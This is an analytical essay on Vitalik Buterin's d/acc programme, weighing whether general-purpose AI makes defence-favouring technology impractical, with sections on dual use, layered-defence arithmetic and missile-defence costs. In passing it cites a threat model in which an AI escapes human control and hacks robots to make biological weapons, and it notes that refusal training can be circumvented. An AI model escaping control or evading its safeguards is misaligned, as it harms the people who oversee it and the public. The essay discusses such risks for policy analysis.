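# Can d/acc work if the most powerful AI tools are general-purpose? The practicality objection

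## What d/acc proposes and what it means for a technology to favour defence

d/acc is a programme for deciding which technologies to speed up. Its author, Vitalik Buterin, co-founded the blockchain network Ethereum. He asks engineers, funders and governments to favour technologies that protect people, and to do so without giving more power to a central authority. The name plays on "e/acc", short for effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technological progress in general to go faster. Critics answer with a practicality objection: the most powerful AI tools will be general-purpose, able to do many kinds of work including both attack and defence, and because they will not favour defence they will defeat such a programme. Whether the critics are right depends partly on what it means for a technology to favour defence, which is less obvious than it sounds.

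*My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) first set out d/acc in November 2023, a month after the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a "techno-optimist manifesto". Andreessen called for renewed enthusiasm about technology and for developing it through markets. Fortune (2023) presented Buterin's 10,000-word essay as a response. Buterin shared much of the enthusiasm, and pointed to a century of rising life expectancy as evidence that delay does harm. He disagreed about the direction technology should take, arguing that some technologies improve the world more reliably than others, that some can undo harm others cause, and that the pursuit of profit alone will not find them. He argued that the ozone layer, for example, is recovering because governments agreed to act.

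That same month OpenAI's board tried and failed to remove the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Buterin saw the episode as an example of what can go wrong when five people hold great power and act on secret information, and he complained that "far too many plans to save the world" depend on such a group. He took seriously the possibility that AI could cause human extinction, but he also feared a dictatorship that AI surveillance would make permanent. He cited nine of his own online polls, in all of which most respondents preferred delaying highly advanced AI by ten years for everyone to letting one company, government or international body monopolise it. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, objected that people who follow Buterin online tend to want alternatives to state-run currency, so their distrust of central solutions is unsurprising.

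The "d" stands for defence, decentralisation, democracy and differential, where "differential" means that some technologies should advance ahead of others. Buterin (2025) summarised the idea in a follow-up essay, *d/acc*, as building technologies that shift the balance from offence towards defence without "handing over more power to centralized authorities".

Buterin sorts defensive technology into the world of atoms and the world of bits, and he divides the world of atoms by scale. Large-scale physical defence includes missile interceptors, but he puts more weight on infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains fail, because he expects that failure to cause most of the deaths in a nuclear war. His example is Starlink, the satellite internet service that helped keep Ukraine connected. He is wary of military technology even in a defender's hands, because whoever builds it for one war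 cannot know who will use it in the next. Small-scale biological defence covers cleaner indoor air, early detection of outbreaks and fast vaccines.

Buterin divides defence in the world of bits by how easily people can agree on who the attacker is. He calls it cyber defence when everybody agrees, as when a thief breaks into a digital wallet, and information defence when they don't, as in disputes over whether a post is misleading. His favourite example of information defence is Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X attach corrections to posts. Information defence is more collective than the other kinds because a group has to reach a judgement first, and Buterin concedes that he is stretching the word "defence" to cover some of these tools.

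### Easy defence and free government

The political half of the programme starts from geography. Switzerland leaves much of its power to its cantons and settles major questions by referendum, and it stayed independent while surrounded by Nazi-held territory. Buterin credits this to good political strategy and mountains. He gives the same explanation for the stateless peoples of Zomia, the Asian highlands described by the scholar James C. Scott. He also cited Sarah Paine's work on maritime and continental powers. As he explained her theory in a 2024 podcast interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, an island power is safe enough to pursue trade, openness and freedom, while a people on the Mongolian steppe, with no barrier to shelter behind, must conquer or be conquered.

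When attacking is hard, a small community can hold off a larger one with its own resources, so it doesn't need to accept a ruler in exchange for safety. If attacking is easy, nobody is safe alone. Buterin expects this to lead to a period of war of all against all, and eventually to rule by the strongest, perhaps by someone who first came forward as a protector.

Good defences also support freedom in a less obvious way, by reducing the need to decide whom to punish. Communities without a central authority find such decisions hard, as Buterin found while advising Gitcoin Grants, a scheme for funding public projects in the Ethereum community. He proposed that people should be able to pay to reduce a project's funding, and "lots of people hated it". If computers are secure, the authorities have less reason to invade everyone's privacy in pursuit of each hacker, and if vaccines arrive quickly,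 there is less reason to go after people who spread disease.

These examples are suggestive but hand-picked. Britain, which Buterin names as an island power, conquered a large part of the world across the same sea that protected it. Castles are an even harder case. Buterin himself cites them as the kind of defence he does not want, because they made attack difficult but protected whoever held the walls, and the people outside had to obey in exchange for shelter. Easier defence helps free communities only if ordinary people control the means of it. Mountains also differ from most inventions in that an invader cannot copy them and use them against the people who live there.

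In his 2025 essay, Buterin tests d/acc by dropping each of its three elements in turn. Without the preference for defence, it becomes decentralised e/acc, which spreads powerful technology as widely as possible. He grants that this may prevent one faction from ruling the world. But it still leaves everyone exposed to catastrophe, or to a self-appointed protector, wherever attack is easier than defence, and it offers no good answer if AIs as a whole take power from humans.

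A version of d/acc without decentralisation would pursue safety through control. In the extreme case, everyone would wear a tag that streams video and sound to machines for inspection. Buterin objects that the central authority can itself be the source of danger. His evidence comes from Covid and is uneven. He can point to the World Health Organization's long delay in acknowledging that the virus is airborne, but he says only that government-funded research "may have been" the pandemic's source.

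Dropping acceleration means trying to slow technology down. Buterin objects that delay sacrifices large benefits and that, without a totalitarian enforcer, whoever cheats gets ahead. He concedes that restraint has sometimes worked, as with nuclear non-proliferation. He would accept legal liability and a pause button for AI hardware as stopgaps, but he does not think slowing down can work forever.

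Buterin still distrusts the idea of a benevolent centre. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) rejects a plan that the blogger Scott Alexander wants to keep open. Under this plan, safety-minded AI companies would race ahead, use their lead to make a very powerful AI safe, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. Buterin argues against it using Alexander's own distinction between symmetric and asymmetric weapons. A symmetric weapon, such as violence, works equally well for either side, while an asymmetric one, such as logical debate, works better for those who are right. One can read d/acc as a search for asymmetric technologies. In *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*, Buterin, Dew and Pande (2026) discuss a similar hope for "sanctuary technology", which would provide safety without removing individual freedom.

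### The offence–defence balance

The offence–defence balance compares how hard it is to attack successfully with how hard it is to prevent or absorb the attack. A technology favours defence when its spread makes protection easier relative to attack. The political scientist Robert Jervis developed the concept in 1978 to explain when states are likely to fight. If attacking brings more benefit than defending, each side has a reason to attack. In land warfare, the traditional rule of thumb is that an invader needs three times the defender's force. Many writers on computer security believe that attackers have the advantage there, though there is no consensus.

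One reason is that they measure different things. Lohn's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collects several rival measures. Some scholars look at stability, meaning how tempting it is to attack. Others compare spending, and infer an offensive advantage if defenders' spending outpaces attackers'. Other possible measures are damage, the influence a weak state gains by threatening a strong one, and inconvenience, such as having to remember thirty passwords.

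These measures can give opposite results. Suppose a bank spends a hundred times as much on security as thieves spend on attacking it, and loses almost nothing. The thieves have the advantage if we compare spending, but the bank does if we compare damage. Even one measure can be hard to apply. Lohn reports that cost estimates for offensive operations vary by a factor of a million. He concludes that defining a single balance is probably neither feasible nor desirable, and that it is more useful to ask whether a new technology shifts the advantage towards offence or defence.

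That conclusion suits d/acc up to a point. Buterin wants technologies that shift the balance towards defence, and we can often tell which way a technology shifts it without settling whether attackers or defenders are ahead. But a shift towards defence may still leave attackers far ahead, which also matters to the people under attack.

### Differential technology development

Buterin calls d/acc a rebranding of differential technology development, with greater emphasis on liberal and democratic values. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced that term, in a slightly different form, in 2002. Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) examines Bostrom's original passage.

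Bostrom argued that bans are unreliable because somebody will probably develop any technology with large commercial potential, and with the most destructive technologies a single breach could be fatal. But people can influence how fast technologies arrive and perhaps in what order. He therefore proposed slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up the beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies, so that defences are ready before many parties can attack. In biology this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons. Nielsen thinks Bostrom dismisses bans too quickly, because an imperfect ban can still be worth having, just as house locks are useful even though they won't stop a determined burglar.

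Buterin's list of biological defences closely resembles Bostrom's, but other parts of Bostrom's 2002 paper would fit poorly in a d/acc manifesto. Bostrom counted surveillance among the technologies that reduce risk. He also counted superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of intellectual work, because it could help people deal with other dangers such as self-replicating nanotechnology. Nielsen objects that such an AI would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. It seems that people can agree on the principle and still want to build quite different things.

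### Dual use

Much of this disagreement comes from dual use, the capacity of one technology to serve harmful ends as well as protective or peaceful ones. Buterin, for example, classes nuclear weapons as favouring offence, and nuclear power as neutral between offence and defence but good for human flourishing. He accepts that some technologies will serve both offence and defence, and that a technology's role may change over time. He compares this to "freedom", a concept people keep using even though they dispute whether heavy taxes reduce or increase it.

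Nielsen doubts that only borderline cases are hard to classify, and concludes that most technologies are "in some sense dual use". He considers a simple test, on which a technology is offensive if one group can use it to kill people in another country, and defensive if the group can use it to save lives. A group could use a vaccine to kill people elsewhere by withholding it, yet nobody would call the vaccine an offensive technology. Nuclear weapons raise the opposite difficulty, since many of the states that own them describe them as defensive. Nielsen thinks it is often clearer to ask whose interest a technology serves, though that is tricky too, because people who spread misinformation often sincerely believe they are helping.

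Nielsen's 2024 notes add harder cases. A nuclear force that can survive a first strike and hit back is a means of devastation, but it may also deter nuclear war. Which effect dominates depends on the owner's institutions and military doctrine. Some well-informed people have told Nielsen that brain–computer interfaces are "obviously" defensive because they could help humans keep pace with AI, while others have told him they are "obviously" offensive because a company or government could use them to dominate individuals. In such cases people are classifying a technology together with its owner and surroundings. Existing technologies are often easy to classify, and Nielsen has no doubts about flame-retardant building materials or safer aircraft. But supporters of d/acc have to choose what to fund years before anyone knows how people will use it.

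### Winning, and winning without a centre

Nielsen's vaccine becomes a weapon only because one group controls the supply. Buterin would prefer vaccines that every village could print to ones that only two or three plants can make. Such vaccines might work no better against the virus, but people would depend much less on a few manufacturers. d/acc holds both that people can make defence win and that defence can win without central control. One can accept either claim without the other.

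Email users have protection against spam, but Buterin observes that the need for it has concentrated email among a few providers and made it very hard to run an independent service. Bostrom was less concerned than Buterin about who holds the advantage. He treated an advance that helps offence and defence equally as neutral, unless it came from "countries we identify as responsible", in which case he counted it as a gain. Buterin cannot make that exception, because he wants technology that keeps people safe whoever is in charge.

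The two claims also face different doubts. The first depends on what nature and engineering allow, and Nielsen fears there may be "recipes for ruin", civilisation-threatening technologies that are trivially easy to make. The second also has an economic problem, because protection that nobody controls is hard to sell. Nielsen points out that even the makers of the Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created. Buterin agrees that removing central points of control gets in the way of many business models, and he looks to new ways of funding public goods to fill the gap. Attackers win if the first claim is false, no matter who runs the defence. If only the second is false, people may well be safe, but they will depend on a protector, which Buterin set out to avoid.

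## The argument that powerful general-purpose AI makes d/acc impractical

Critics who raise the practicality objection believe that once AI is powerful enough, either attackers will win or people will stay safe by depending on a protector. They rarely spell out the whole argument, and different critics rely on different parts of it, but one can reconstruct it as four premises and a conclusion.

1. The most powerful AI tools will be general-purpose.
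2. A general-purpose tool helps attackers as readily as it helps defenders.
3. Competition will push everyone to adopt such tools in preference to narrower ones that only protect.
4. Attackers need to find only one gap, while defenders must close them all.
5. Therefore defence will fail, unless a central authority controls who can use the tools.

The objection has a weak form and a strong form. In the weak form, AI helps attackers and defenders equally, but an attacker needs to find only one gap. Anyone making this argument has to show that equal help would still leave defenders unable to close enough gaps. In the strong form, AI helps attackers more. This claim needs evidence about particular kinds of attack, because what is true of computer viruses may not be true of biological ones.

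Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, start from the weak form and move some way towards the strong one. They regard advanced AI systems as generally neutral between attack and defence. Pattern-recognition software, for example, can help a company spot an intruder or help the intruder escape notice. The same system may favour attack in one field and defence in another, depending on who has access to it, what safeguards it has and how well governments regulate it. But they also think attacking is often easier. Almost anyone can make a deepfake (a convincing fake video or recording), while catching deepfakes takes cooperation between many organisations and constant adjustment as the fakes improve. They support this with examples and leave measurement to future work.

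### Generality and dual use

It is hard to dispute that the most powerful tools will be general-purpose, since the leading AI models already write software, analyse data and answer questions about biology. Nielsen has made the fullest case that such tools must help attackers as well as defenders. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he argued that people want AI that understands the world deeply because of the enormous benefits, but that the same understanding will uncover dangerous truths close to the useful ones. Quantum mechanics helped give the world semiconductors and much of modern molecular biology, but also nuclear weapons, and he does not think people could have had the benefits without the weapons.

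Nielsen (2026) gives a biological example in *Which Future?*. Some gene therapies use a modified virus to carry a gene into a patient's cells, so their designers need to know how a virus infects people and avoids the immune system. Somebody designing a pandemic would want to know the same things.

AI companies try to separate the two uses by training their models to refuse dangerous requests. Nielsen expects this separation to be unstable. People disagree about which truths are too dangerous to share, and armed forces, open-source groups and idealists who value knowledge for its own sake may all reject the limits that companies place on consumer products. By contrast, everyone shares the goal of understanding reality. He concludes that it will always be easier to build an unrestricted system than a restricted one.

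Generality matters less to this argument than the critics' wording suggests. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is narrow, yet Corsi and colleagues cite it as potentially useful both for discovering treatments and for designing harmful biological agents. Supporters of d/acc therefore can't avoid the problem just by funding specialised AI. However, people can still use a dual-use tool to make things that are almost purely protective, such as an air filter designed by a general-purpose AI.

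### The pressure to adopt general tools

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a proposal for national security policy, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe how competition could make general-purpose AI hard to refuse. They expect companies to use AI first for emails and administration, then to supervise departments and manage supply chains too complex for any person to follow. In their view, managers who hold back will lose to rivals who don't, and an army without AI will be no match for one that has it. They are worried about people gradually losing control of their own institutions, but the same pressure applies to d/acc, because a country that used only protective tools might become too poor or too weak to maintain them.

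Buterin accepts that the incentive to build powerful AI is strong. He told 80,000 Hours that anyone who built something one step short of a catastrophic superintelligence would have an amazing product worth trillions of dollars, and that a country in the same position might be able to take over the world.

Buterin asks people to put extra effort into protective technology. A hospital can do this by cleaning its air while still using a general-purpose AI for diagnosis. Competition would probably defeat d/acc if it made the stronger demand that people use only narrow protective tools.

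Competition does more damage through its effect on which projects get money and talent. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that most criticism of d/acc had been about who would pay for it or what happens if superintelligence is only five years away. He also admitted that the label is easy to abuse. When he recommends something to the Ethereum community, he said, people change perhaps 10% of what they do and redescribe the other 90% as furthering his vision. An AI company could likewise call its general-purpose model a defensive technology because some customers use it for defence.

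### One gap is enough

Hendrycks and colleagues hold the strong form of the objection, but only for certain fields. In biology, they argue, a new pathogen can spread while scientists are still working on a cure. Power grids and water systems suffer from what they call "patch lag", the delay between the discovery of a software flaw and its repair. Operators often cannot stop the machinery to install an update. Sometimes the software's maker has gone out of business, or other equipment depends on the old version. Flaws can therefore stay open for years or decades, and AI could let a novice search for them across many targets. They make an exception for frequently updated software, such as Google's Chrome browser. They also cite the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan to intercept Soviet nuclear missiles, as a case where heavy investment failed to overcome the attacker's advantage.

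They conclude from this that people should spread dual-use technology widely if it favours defence, and restrict it if it favours attack and could cause a catastrophe. A supporter of d/acc could accept much of that, but a general-purpose AI may meet both descriptions, because the model that repairs a browser may also help someone attack a water system.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, apply the argument to d/acc. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development. They point out that if powerful AI spreads to everyone, it will reach terrorists, and threats of retaliation do not deter people who are willing to die. Defenders would therefore need technology that works in every relevant field to block each weapon of mass destruction. They call this "a very strong requirement"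 and do not expect anyone to meet it. They think strict controls on the supply of dangerous materials and equipment would improve the odds but would probably require much more government than d/acc's supporters have in mind. They concede that speeding up defence could avoid some risks.

People who hold this view can still accept that defence sometimes has the advantage. The usual example is cryptography, the mathematics of keeping messages secret and proving who sent them, because people can use it without asking anyone to protect them. But if there is even one cheap, catastrophic weapon that is impossible to defend against, giving everyone powerful AI for their own protection would also give it to whoever wants to build that weapon, and cryptography would not help the victims.

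### Recipes for ruin

Such a weapon would be what Nielsen calls a recipe for ruin, meaning one that could end humanity or kill, say, more than 90% of people. A world in which such recipes exist is an example of what Bostrom calls a vulnerable world, in which some discoverable technology would by default devastate civilisation. Nielsen discussed the danger in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), two months before Buterin published his essay.

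Nobody knows of a recipe for ruin today. Nielsen's candidates include engineered viruses, bacteria built from mirror-image molecules, and nuclear weapons that almost anyone could make. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that one way to make a bomb was so simple that he did not want to describe it. After McPhee published the remark, at least two people worked out plausible designs of their own. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built such a bomb, and Nielsen suggests that the obstacle is getting uranium or plutonium. This is alarming, but it is also encouraging, because a bomb with a simple design can still be hard to build if governments can guard a scarce ingredient.

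Nielsen also recalls Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. Its designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons but got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would do nothing. The episode shows that good scientists can miss a dangerous possibility, but it is weak evidence that recipes for ruin exist, because only a rich government could have built the bomb.

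Nielsen responded to d/acc the day after publishing his notes on Buterin's essay, in an update on what had become his main concern. D/acc seems very sensible to him if the world is fundamentally friendly, but if recipes for ruin exist, he sees it as a good start that doesn't address the worst problem, because the only sensible way to govern such a recipe is probably never to learn it. Superintelligence makes it harder to avoid learning one, since it could quickly discover what human scientists would have taken centuries to find, or never found.

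Nielsen thinks the best reply to this worry is that people deal with dangers as they arise. They have controlled dangerous materials, made treaties and repaired much of the damage from earlier inventions, and in future they would have AI to help. He accepts that this has mostly worked, but doubts that institutions will have time to adapt if AI improves very quickly. His example of a sudden jump is the atomic bomb. Admiral William Leahy, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff and had taught physics and chemistry, assured President Truman that it would never go off.

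Leahy's mistake shows how badly an expert can misjudge a new technology. It is weaker evidence that institutions cannot respond, because governments did later restrict access to bomb materials. A better reason to doubt institutions is that acid rain and the hole in the ozone layer developed slowly and left enough people alive to respond. Success against such problems is little evidence that institutions could handle a weapon that could kill most people the first time someone used it.

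By 2026, in *Which Future?*, Nielsen had changed the question from whether the world is vulnerable to how vulnerable it is. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not threaten human survival. By 1960 they plausibly could, though doing so would have taken a sizeable share of the world's resources. He thinks that bioengineering has now put world-changing destruction within reach of smaller groups at much lower cost. He also rejects the idea that every possible invention is bound to be made, because there are far too many possibilities for people to explore them all.

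Treating vulnerability as a matter of degree is more favourable to d/acc, because it then helps to make a weapon more expensive, slower to build or less deadly. If the only question is whether a recipe for ruin exists, a single one makes every other defence look pointless. Nielsen remains pessimistic, however. He thinks superintelligence would very likely find recipes for ruin, and he warns that defences often depend on coordination across a whole society, which is much slower than discovery.

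### The arithmetic of gaps and layers

Critics worry that defenders must succeed everywhere, and a simple calculation shows why. If a society faces 20 independent threats and has a 95% chance of stopping each one, its chance of stopping all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36%. To have a 95% chance of stopping them all, it would need about a 99.7% chance of stopping each one.

This assumes that all 20 attacks happen. If an attacker has the resources for only one, the defenders still have a 95% chance of stopping it. But attackers look for weak spots. If 19 of the defences are nearly perfect and the last works half the time, an informed attacker will choose that one and succeed half the time, and money spent improving the other 19 is wasted. This is why Barnett and Scher insist that defence must work in every relevant field.

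Defenders can also put several obstacles in the way of a single attack, so no one obstacle has to be very good. Suppose three independent layers each stop 80% of attempts. The chance that an attempt gets past all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, so together they stop 99.2%. Against a pandemic, the layers might be checks on orders for dangerous DNA, early detection of outbreaks and cleaner indoor air.

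Combining the two calculations gives about an 85% chance of stopping all 20 threats with three such layers against each, and 97% with four. Each new layer cuts the chance that a given threat gets through to a fifth, while each new threat raises the overall chance of failure only slightly. Even with 200 threats, five layers against each would stop them all about 94% of the time. So the cost of defence need not rise as steeply with the number of threats as some critics expect, provided that the layers are independent and defenders can afford them.

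Nielsen uses fire as an example of a danger that people contain in roughly this way. Starting a fire is much easier than defending against one, but nobody tries to make matches that can't burn houses down. People rely instead on safer materials, building codes, alarms and fire brigades, which together cost the United States more than $300 billion a year as of 2014. The example supports d/acc by showing that a society can live with a cheap and dangerous tool in everyone's hands. However, the defence is expensive and relies on building codes that many people dislike. Fire also doesn't adapt to get around defences, as an intelligent adversary might.

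An intelligent attacker does, which is one reason real layers are often less independent than the calculation assumes. A virus designed to look unfamiliar might get past both a test and a vaccine if both recognise the same part of it. Layers can also share a hidden dependency, such as one power supply or one piece of software. If there is a 5% chance of a failure that disables all three layers at once, the chance of stopping an attack falls from 99.2% to about 94%, which makes a successful attack more than seven times as likely.

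An attacker might also overload the defences, for example by releasing two diseases at once so that both strain the same hospitals and laboratories. Or the attacker might keep trying. Layers that together stop 99.2% of attempts have only about a 45% chance of stopping all of 100 attempts, and AI could make attempts much cheaper.

If many groups build their defences in different ways, a single mistake is less likely to disable them all. This is a good argument for d/acc's decentralised approach, but the advantage shrinks if every group uses the same AI model to design its defences. And when a threat is contagious, the least protected place can put everyone else at risk, so it may not be enough for most communities to defend themselves well.

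### From a neutral tool to an uneven contest

Even if AI is perfectly neutral, attackers would not necessarily win. Equal help can have unequal results because attackers and defenders are trying to do different things. Buterin gave 80,000 Hours the example of an AI that can find every bug in a piece of software. If everyone has it, developers will run it and fix the bugs before they release their code, so attackers who run it afterwards will find nothing left to exploit.

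His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that this might be true only of contests between machines. Programmers can rewrite faulty code almost at will, but nobody can rewrite everyone's genes to remove a weakness that a machine finds in the human body. Buterin replied that people need machines to protect them as they deal with the world, such as digital wallets that warn their owners before a suspicious payment and show what it would do. This is a reasonable answer to fraud, but to protect against biological viruses, people would have to install something like air filters or sensors in a great many buildings.

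Resources may also favour defenders. Governments, hospitals and software companies have far more money than most criminals, and if AI multiplies what everyone can do by the same factor, the richer side gains more in absolute terms. But a terrorist needs only enough skill to carry out one attack, and a neutral tool may give him that skill.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo illustrates the threshold. By the mid-1990s it had more than 10,000 recruits, some with considerable scientific training, and its leaders were trying to bring about the apocalypse. According to a historian whom Nielsen cites, police found that the cult had enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill more than four million people. Yet its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13, though Hendrycks and colleagues note that it injured over 5,000. The cult had the will and much of the material, but it mainly lacked competence, which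 a good general-purpose AI supplies. Defenders would have the same AI, but making a government's scientists more capable may do little to offset making a group like Aum capable for the first time.

Earlier access could help defenders with this problem. Wiblin suggested to Buterin that if responsible people had the best AI for finding flaws, they could share what they learned so that others could repair their systems before attackers caught up. Corsi and colleagues also think access has an especially strong effect on the balance between offense and defense, though they point out that tight restrictions can limit defensive uses as well as offensive ones. This reply is awkward for d/acc because someone has to decide who is responsible enough to go first, and whoever has the best AI before everyone else holds the sort of power that Buterin distrusts. A head start of a few weeks for the people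 who maintain widely used software might be tolerable, but accepting a permanent one would mean conceding much of the critics' conclusion.

That conclusion also needs its own argument. A central authority would face the same problem as everyone else if it had to stop every attempt to build a recipe for ruin. It might do better because it could restrict materials and equipment, but critics have to show this, not infer it from the weakness of decentralised defence.

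### Whether strength in one area can offset weakness in another

Wiblin presented Buterin with the computer scientist Wei Dai's version of the strong objection. Dai had argued that AI will probably speed up research in every direction at once, and that even one direction favouring attack could be enough to cause extinction or destabilise the world. He thought it would take great luck for every branch of technology to favour defence.

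Buterin replied to 80,000 Hours that one area favouring attack is not in itself a failure, because areas that favour defence can compensate for it, as he said had happened many times. Cannons made castles useless, yet it isn't clear to him that physical warfare as a whole favours attack more than it did a thousand years ago. He also said that technology might eventually settle at a point that is fairly good for defenders, but that rapid jumps along the way can upset the assumptions that keep countries at peace and tempt someone to attack.

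The cannon example is poor if physical warfare includes nuclear weapons, which Buterin classes as favouring offence. More fundamentally, he doesn't explain how the compensation is supposed to work. Better software security, for example, doesn't help someone who has caught an engineered disease.

There seem to be two ways d/acc could work. First, the total harm may be tolerable even if some kinds of harm increase, so a society with more fraud but much less burglary may be better off overall. Second, an attack may have to pass through the well-defended area to reach its victim. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI that escapes human control, hacks household and factory robots, and uses them to make and spread biological weapons. If the robots are secure, that plan fails before the AI can make any weapons. Buterin similarly said that fixing cybersecurity would prevent the whole class of disasters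 in which a superintelligence hacks things.

Neither way helps against a single fatal attack that avoids the strong defences. A terrorist working alone in a laboratory may not need to hack anything, and if he can kill nearly everyone, no reduction in fraud or burglary will make up for it. So Buterin's reply answers the claim that one weak area must ruin the whole programme, but it fails if that area contains a recipe for ruin. He seemed to allow for this when he told 80,000 Hours that it might become clear over the following decade that some sectors have to slow down as well.

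### Three questions to ask of a technology

Whether the objection succeeds in a particular field depends largely on facts about that field. One is whether defence is cheaper at the margin, meaning that adding more of it costs less than the extra attack it stops. Suppose attackers can add another weapon for $1 million and defenders must spend $3 million to stop it. Even if rich defenders are well ahead today, determined attackers can wear them down by adding more weapons. If the costs are reversed, the attackers will run out of money first. Total spending doesn't show whether defence is cheaper at the margin, because a defender who has already spent a great deal may still get good value from the next dollar. Where one successful attack would be fatal, defenders must also be able to afford enough layers of defence to make one extremely unlikely.

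Another question is whether the defence works without a central operator. The critics accept that defence might succeed under central control, so a technology that protects people only while one company or government runs it doesn't refute their argument, however well it works. Independence from central control is a matter of degree. Householders own their smoke alarms and nobody can switch them all off at once, even though a government may require them.

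If the most powerful AI tools are general-purpose and competition spreads them to everyone, the remaining question is whether stronger AI widens or narrows the defender's advantage. Knowing that defence works today is not enough to answer it, because better AI would help both attackers and defenders, and the balance between them may change over time. Buterin's perfect bug-finder would favour defenders once everyone had repaired their software, but when it was first released, attackers could also use it to find every flaw that nobody had yet repaired.

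## Missile defence: where attack has stayed cheaper

Critics of d/acc often point to missile defence, because attackers still have the advantage after decades of heavy American spending. Lamb and Grego (2026), in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, put that spending at more than $500 billion over roughly seventy years, much of it on stopping intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). They add that nobody has demonstrated a system that can stop even one ICBM under the conditions of a nuclear attack.

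### Why interception is hard

An ICBM's engines burn for three to five minutes. Its warhead then coasts through space, for 20 to 30 minutes on a flight from North Korea to the United States, and falls through the atmosphere in less than a minute. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) explains why each phase is difficult for defenders.

Defenders have the most time to shoot during the long middle phase of flight. But space has no air to slow light objects more than heavy ones, so a balloon follows the same path as a warhead. An attacker can release many metal-coated balloons that look like warheads to radar and infrared sensors, or hide the warhead itself inside a balloon. Defenders then have to fire at everything that could be the warhead, and each interceptor has to hit an object about a metre long travelling at more than 7 kilometres per second. The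 attacker can also set off a nuclear explosion high above the Earth to disrupt the radars.

Air resistance exposes light decoys in the last phase of flight, but so little time is left by then that interceptors must already be close to whatever they protect. An attacker can aim elsewhere, fire more missiles than the defenders have interceptors, or use a different weapon, such as a cruise missile or a short-range missile fired from a ship near the coast. Stopping most warheads is not enough, because a single one could kill a million people in a large city.

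That leaves the first few minutes of flight, before the missile has released any decoys. To hit it then, an interceptor has to be nearby at launch. For missiles deep inside Russia or China, the most popular proposal is to keep interceptors in orbit.

### The Strategic Defense Initiative and Nitze's test

President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) in March 1983, hoping to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength* (2026) describes a plan for layers of interceptors and beam weapons that would attack missiles in every phase of flight. Early projections put the cost at about $26 billion for the first six years, before any decision to deploy.

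On 20 February 1985 Paul Nitze, Reagan's most experienced adviser on arms control, told an audience in Philadelphia what conditions a missile defence had to meet before the United States would deploy it. According to Michael Krepon's *Nitze's Strategic Concept* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010), it had to be feasible, survivable and "cost-effective at the margin", meaning that adding to the defence had to cost less than adding to the attack. According to Time magazine, Nitze feared that a fragile defence would tempt an enemy to strike it first, and that a defence that cost more than the weapons it stopped would start a new arms race. If the technology fell short, he said of such defences, "we are not about to deploy them".

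Krepon thinks the conditions also served a political purpose. Officials who wanted an arms deal with the Soviet Union could use them to hold SDI back, and SDI's supporters could hardly object to such sensible conditions. Nitze may therefore have had a political reason to make them strict, but his reasoning about costs doesn't depend on his motives.

By 1990 the leading proposal was Brilliant Pebbles, a swarm of small satellites that would each spot a rising missile and ram it. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Lair, Lewis and Stein, 2026) reports that the first phase was to include 4,600 of them, at about $3.4 million each in today's money. Most designs assumed an interceptor that could reach 6 kilometres per second, but when Boeing began work on the problem in 1987, the best available technology would have reached about 1 kilometre per second.

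The government cancelled Brilliant Pebbles in 1993. *Missile Defense Reimagined*, an account of SDI's legacy, attributes the wider programme's failure to reach deployment to the collapse of the Soviet Union, immature technology, and worries about cost, treaties and stability. So the cancellation alone doesn't prove that the system failed Nitze's test. Two of its supporters, the physicists Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller, calculated in 1990 that it would pass. But they assumed that interceptors would have 600 seconds to reach a Soviet SS-18 missile before it released its last warhead. Lair and colleagues calculate that the missile's engines burned for only 245 to 264 seconds, and an interceptor arriving near the end of the 600 seconds would reach the missile after it had released nine of its ten warheads.

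### The price of one more missile

Lair and colleagues use Canavan and Teller's method to estimate what a similar system would cost today. Satellites circle the Earth, so at any moment most are too far from the launch site to help. Suppose a missile's engines burn for 190 seconds and the defender needs 30 seconds to detect the launch and fire. An interceptor that flies at 4 kilometres per second can travel 640 kilometres in the remaining 160 seconds.

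The number of satellites needed is roughly

N = n × 4R² sin L ÷ (vt + r)²

where n is the number of missiles launched together, R the Earth's radius, L the latitude of the northernmost launch site, v the interceptor's speed, t the time it has, and r the radius of the missile field. For the 110 silos at Hami in northern China, this gives about 27,300 satellites. Only about one in 250 would be within reach when the missiles rose, which is just enough for one shot at each.

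Lair and colleagues put the initial cost at $118 billion, plus $23.5 billion a year to replace satellites that fail or fall out of orbit. Even with an assumed price of $1.3 million per interceptor, which they consider unrealistically low, the defender pays nearly $1.1 billion for each attacking missile. The cost rises in proportion to the number of missiles, so adding one to the same field would require about 250 more satellites and another $1.1 billion. An ICBM costs far less than that. China could also add cheap unarmed missiles, which would draw interceptors just as well.

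Todd Harrison, a defence budget analyst, found a similar pattern with his own simulator. In his simulations, stopping 5 missiles would take 5,000 interceptors in orbit and stopping 250 would take 250,000, according to Space4Peace's *The spreadsheet behind the Golden Dome sticker shock*.

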